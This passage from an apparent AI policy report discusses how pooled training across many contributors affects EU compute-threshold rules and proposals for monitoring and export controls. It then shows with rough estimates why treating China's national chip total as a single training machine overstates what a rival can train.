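Pooling weakens the EU's rules less than that comparison suggests, because the duties depend on who puts a model on the market, not on where the chips are. Covenant AI announced its model publicly and described how it was trained, so nobody needed to find a data centre to know about it. Pooling is a bigger problem for rules that try to detect or stop training before a model is released.

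Reinforcement learning could reduce the margin. Transformer notes that companies may spread more of their training across smaller facilities as this stage becomes more important. The compute would still count, at least in the EU. The Commission's total for the upper threshold includes compute used to generate private training data with a model, even if the developer discards the data. Attempts generated for reinforcement learning seem to qualify. However, when hundreds of contributors have generated these attempts, checking the total is harder than deciding what it should include.

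Kryś and colleagues propose combining customer identification, monitoring of cloud workloads, and mechanisms built into chips. They say that work on the first two is moving too slowly and that methods for detecting divided runs are still at an early stage. Customer identification also would not cover people who own their hardware. Controls on chip sales would matter more for these owners, and Kryś and colleagues suggest giving more weight to memory and to the connections inside servers in export rules.

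They don't argue that governments should suppress pooled training. It could give more people a say in AI and make a few large companies less dominant, and if pooled models stay well behind the best ones while defences improve, intervention may be unnecessary. They also expect large companies to keep their lead, and largely agree with Heim and Pilz on this.

### Mistaking a national total for one machine

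Regulators can also make the opposite mistake and treat all of a country's chips as if they could train one model. China's 2,592 EFLOPS (section 4) is easy to misread this way. The rough estimates below show how much training different parts of that capacity could do in 100 days at 30 per cent of peak speed. The second and third assume that a card in the Zhengzhou cluster is half as fast as an H100.

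- All of China's AI chips could perform 6.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 13 times the compute used for Grok 4.
- The 100,000 cards in Zhengzhou could perform 1.3 × 10^26, about a quarter of Grok 4's.
- The 10,000 or so cards that developers have used there for pretraining could perform 1.3 × 10^25.

The first figure is about 500 times the third. A government that took the national total at face value could badly overestimate how large a model a rival can train, and might loosen its own safety rules or tighten export controls for the wrong reason.

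The largest single cluster doesn't strictly limit the size of a training run either, since one organisation can link several clusters. The best-documented case in China is the Di-PS run across nine clusters (section 7), but it used 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times less than an estimate based on the national total.
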